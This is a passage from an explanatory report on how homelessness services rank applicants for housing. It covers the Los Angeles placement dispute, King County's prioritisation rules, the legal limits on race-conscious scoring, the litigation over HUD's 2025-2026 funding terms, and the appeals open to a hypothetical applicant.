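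The next day the Office of Mayor Karen Bass (2026) issued a release titled *Mayor Bass, City Councilmembers Announce New Direction for Homelessness Services in L.A.* According to Newsroom America's *L.A. to Gain Control Over Who Gets Housed in City-Funded Units* (2026), which relays the release, the tentative agreement would let the city administer placement into permanent supportive housing and other affordable housing that it funds, and give it more say in the Continuum of Care's policies. Officials still had to make the agreement binding.

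The city's main evidence is that staff offer 91 percent of the units in the city meant for homeless people to households from anywhere in the county, with no preference for people in the city. People in the city are eligible for those units too. In a letter about the county's plans for LAHSA, the Office of Mayor Karen Bass put the city's share of the county's homeless population at 60 percent. If staff offered homes in proportion to population, then for every 100 units, about 55 of the 91 would go to people in the city. Reserving all 91 for them would shift about 36 homes to them from people elsewhere in the county.

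The change would be drastic for the people who lost those 36 homes. Someone sleeping in a car in Inglewood, a separate city within the county, might be as ill as someone sleeping a few streets away in Los Angeles but would have no chance of getting one. If the city does provide most of the region's housing, as its leaders insist, people elsewhere would have few other places to apply. The city's best argument is that its taxpayers may stop supporting new buildings if their own neighbours stay on the street, and that other cities have less reason to build while their residents can use Los Angeles's housing.

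The 91 percent figure also suggests that the 2023 exception for shelter residents had made little difference by then, perhaps because few developers used it.

The county publicly supported a regional system. Carter Hewgley, of its new homelessness department, promised to work with every city towards a "coordinated, effective and equitable response", according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026). Supervisor Kathryn Barger described the agreement as covering data sharing and "housing placement priorities", which is vaguer than the control the mayor announced. The CoC let the county go ahead with the data-sharing agreement. Its members had chosen the county to run coordinated entry, but they had not voted on whether people in the city should get priority.

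### King County ranks people by their own estimate

Seattle's experience shows that a bad score is hard to replace. King County stopped ranking people by the VI-SPDAT in October 2020 because the questions were invasive and perpetuated racial inequity, according to *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a set of slides from the King County Regional Homelessness Authority for its coordinated entry committee. During the pandemic, the county used medical records, with help from the public health department, to find people at high risk from COVID-19.

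Since April 2023 the authority has given first priority to people who report the longest current spell of homelessness, followed by people fleeing violence and then people living outside shelters. The authority doesn't explain in the slides why it lost the use of medical records. Its permission to use them may have been tied to the pandemic, since the new rule took effect as the federal public health emergency was ending. One advantage of using a self-reported length of time was that staff could collect it without any other agency's data.

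Ruth's rank depends heavily on what she thinks a spell of homelessness is. She has spent 14 months in her car and in shelters, but her latest stay in the car has lasted only four. If she thinks her weeks on her sister's sofa ended the earlier spells, she will answer "four months" and rank below Dale, who has been homeless for six. If she counts from the loss of her last stable home, she will answer "over a year" and rank above him.

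The authority faulted the rule for relying on people's own reports, lacking equity, and ignoring pregnancy and domestic violence as sources of vulnerability. It seems to have thought the rule ranked survivors of domestic violence too low. It also said the rule failed to reflect other known risk factors for chronic homelessness, including age, race, gender identity and illness.

In June 2025 the authority proposed a pilot. Staff at two providers, DESC and CCA, would use a short version of DESC's Vulnerability Assessment Tool with people in their shelters, then use the results to fill their own PSH. The pilot would replace memory with an assessment, but it was also meant to move people from shelter beds into PSH. Ruth could not get one of those units while living in her car. The authority warned that even a better assessment would produce ties.

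The CoC wanted to use administrative data again in the long run, because it considered that data less invasive and better than its own homelessness database. Other agencies hold those records and can therefore limit which objectives a CoC can pursue. For example, a CoC that wants to house the people most likely to die can't easily find them without medical data.

### Can a score count race?

King County listed race as a risk factor for chronic homelessness, but it could not simply give people points for it. The Fair Housing Act forbids denying someone housing because of race, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. HUD's 2017 notice applies these laws to coordinated entry by barring CoCs from using assessment data to prioritise people by race or another protected characteristic.

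Public bodies must also follow the Constitution's equal protection clause. Courts allow a government to treat people differently by race only if it has a compelling reason and uses the narrowest means. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in 2023, when it ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

Suppose a county proves that its survey scores Black people two points too low on average. Adding two points to every Black applicant's score would be very risky legally, and it would be inaccurate because the survey doesn't underrate every Black applicant by the same amount. The county would face much less legal risk if it removed the questions that cause the error, or gave more weight to answers that predict harm equally well for everyone. It can also compare results by race to check whether the change worked.

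The law may even require a county to fix a survey that has discriminatory effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that a policy without adequate justification can violate the Fair Housing Act through its effects, even if no one intended to discriminate. It also warned against remedies that use racial quotas. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not repeal the statute, and private parties can still sue.

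It is less clear whether a county may choose a race-neutral factor because of its racial effect. Alameda County's consultants recommended points for zip codes, and CESTTRR's researchers adjusted the data behind their survey, both to narrow racial gaps. Neither method gives anyone points for race, but an opponent could argue that race motivated both choices. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy against a similar argument, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. The ruling is encouraging for the counties, but it concerned a school, and a court could treat scarce housing differently.

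### What will the federal government pay for?

HUD can change who gets housed without altering anyone's score, by changing which programmes it funds. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to end support for Housing First, the policy of offering people a home without first requiring sobriety or treatment. That November, HUD published funding terms that capped permanent housing at 30 percent of each CoC's grant. Secretary Scott Turner said HUD would judge success by how many people recovered and became self-sufficient, instead of by how much it spent or how many housing units it filled.

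HUD tried again with new terms in June 2026. *Homelessness Agency Shuffles Project List to Include More Housing* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the terms reserved $1.3 billion of the roughly $4 billion a year for programmes that had never received federal funding. HUD strongly preferred to fund transitional housing and support services with this money. It also penalised programmes that don't make services such as drug treatment a condition of housing.

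The best argument for time limits is that they create vacancies. Over ten years, ten flats used as PSH might house the same ten people throughout, but could house 50 with a two-year limit. The risks invented earlier for Ruth and Dale show when this would be an improvement, if transitional housing worked as well for them as RRH.

| Use of ten flats over ten years | People housed | Returns to homelessness prevented, if all are like Ruth | Returns prevented, if all are like Dale |
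|---|---|---|---|
| PSH | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Two-year limit | 50 | 22.5 | 5 |

Time-limited help does far more good for people like Ruth, who can manage once it ends, than for people like Dale, who can't. HUD's terms would therefore shift money towards people who are likely to become independent. A treatment requirement would shift it further, since Dale could rank first on a coordinated entry score and still lose his home by refusing treatment.

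The table leaves out the people who already live in PSH. When HUD stops renewing a project's grant, its tenants may lose their homes, and some will rejoin the list that Ruth is on. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Five Ways HUD’s Continuum of Care Funding Notices Would Undermine Effective Homelessness* (2026) estimates that 100,000 or more formerly homeless people would lose assistance. The Center, a think tank, opposes the changes and calls the alternatives less effective and punitive. DeMotte's *HUD wants to overhaul a homelessness response program* (2026) reports critics' estimate that more than 5,000 people in Texas were at risk of becoming homeless again.

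Chronic homelessness reached a record high in 2025 despite years of investment in PSH, as HUD's supporters can point out. This is better evidence that there was too little PSH than that PSH doesn't work for its tenants, because supply had not kept up with need and most tenants stayed housed.

HUD was also inconsistent about local choice. It told CoCs to set their own priorities for PSH, and in the same month it published terms that would have left many of them with less PSH to allocate.

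Twenty states and the National Alliance to End Homelessness sued over the new requirements. On 29 June 2026, federal judge Mary McElroy ruled that HUD had broken the law with its first set of changes. She found "unreasoned decision making" and a failure to forecast the harm from disrupted funding, according to The Real Deal's *States defeat Trump administration in HUD homelessness funds case* (2026). But she did not issue a permanent injunction, so HUD could try again.

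McElroy ruled against the June 2026 terms on 7 August (Raw Story, *Trump's HUD walloped in court again as MAGA official's 'slush fund' crusade*, 2026). In mid-September an appeals court lifted the block on the terms, which let HUD collect and review applications while the case continued (Nehme, *Many in CT could lose housing as court OKs HUD funding changes*, 2026).

On 20 November the district court in Rhode Island struck down key parts of the 2026 terms, including the $1.3 billion reserve and the penalty for programmes that don't require services (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Win in Lawsuit Blocking Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt*, 2026). The National Homelessness Law Center counts this as the administration's fourth defeat (*Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time*, 2026), though HUD can still appeal.

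The ruling changed local plans within days. Barnett reports that the reserve had forced King County's homelessness authority to cut its main request for existing permanent housing by as much as 58 percent. On 25 November the authority's CoC board approved a new list that put threatened housing projects first. Thirteen projects lost their places, including a day shelter, legal services and transitional housing. Providers had designed some of these to fit HUD's terms. Jeff Simms, the authority's chief program officer, said many of the new projects were good, but that keeping existing programmes going and protecting permanent housing came first.

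Congress could settle the matter by writing the funding terms into law. So far it has rejected the administration's proposals to abolish the grant programme and has increased its funding, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

### What can an applicant do?

An applicant has far less power than any of these bodies, but she can sometimes correct her own case. Ruth should first ask to see her record. HUD's 2004 privacy standards for homelessness databases generally let people inspect and copy the information held about them and ask for corrections. Case managers in Los Angeles had instructions not to *volunteer* the score, which is not the same as refusing it to someone who asks.

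What she should request next depends on what went wrong:

| Problem | What Ruth can request | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| A worker recorded four months of homelessness instead of 14 | A correction | Her place in a queue ordered by time |
| She hid her depression from the first interviewer | A new survey | Her score |
| Her ID is missing from the database | Help replacing or uploading it | Whether staff can match her at all |
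| The survey gives too little weight to her lung disease | A case conference | Her own place, but not the weight |
| She missed a deadline because she was in hospital | More time, as a disability accommodation | Whether she loses the offer |

If staff refuse, Ruth can appeal. HUD's 2017 notice requires every CoC to provide a way to appeal, but CoCs design their own procedures, and the 2023 Los Angeles matching guidance doesn't describe one. She would have firmer rights only once she was a tenant. Before a provider can end a tenant's assistance under the CoC programme, federal rules require written notice and a review by someone other than the person who made the decision.

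An appeal works best when staff have misapplied the rule. If they applied it correctly but the rule gives little weight to lung disease, Ruth has no error to point to. Appeals can also reproduce the inequalities of the interview, because people with a lawyer or a determined caseworker are more likely to file and win.

She would have to go to the CoC to change the rule itself. In Los Angeles, anyone could join its general membership and probably vote in October 2026, according to LA Local's *Here’s how you can weigh in on LA’s homelessness response* (2026). Its members include homeless people. With 319 votes cast on 13 October, a few dozen applicants could have made up a noticeable share. But the vote was on which agency should run the system, not whom it should house first.
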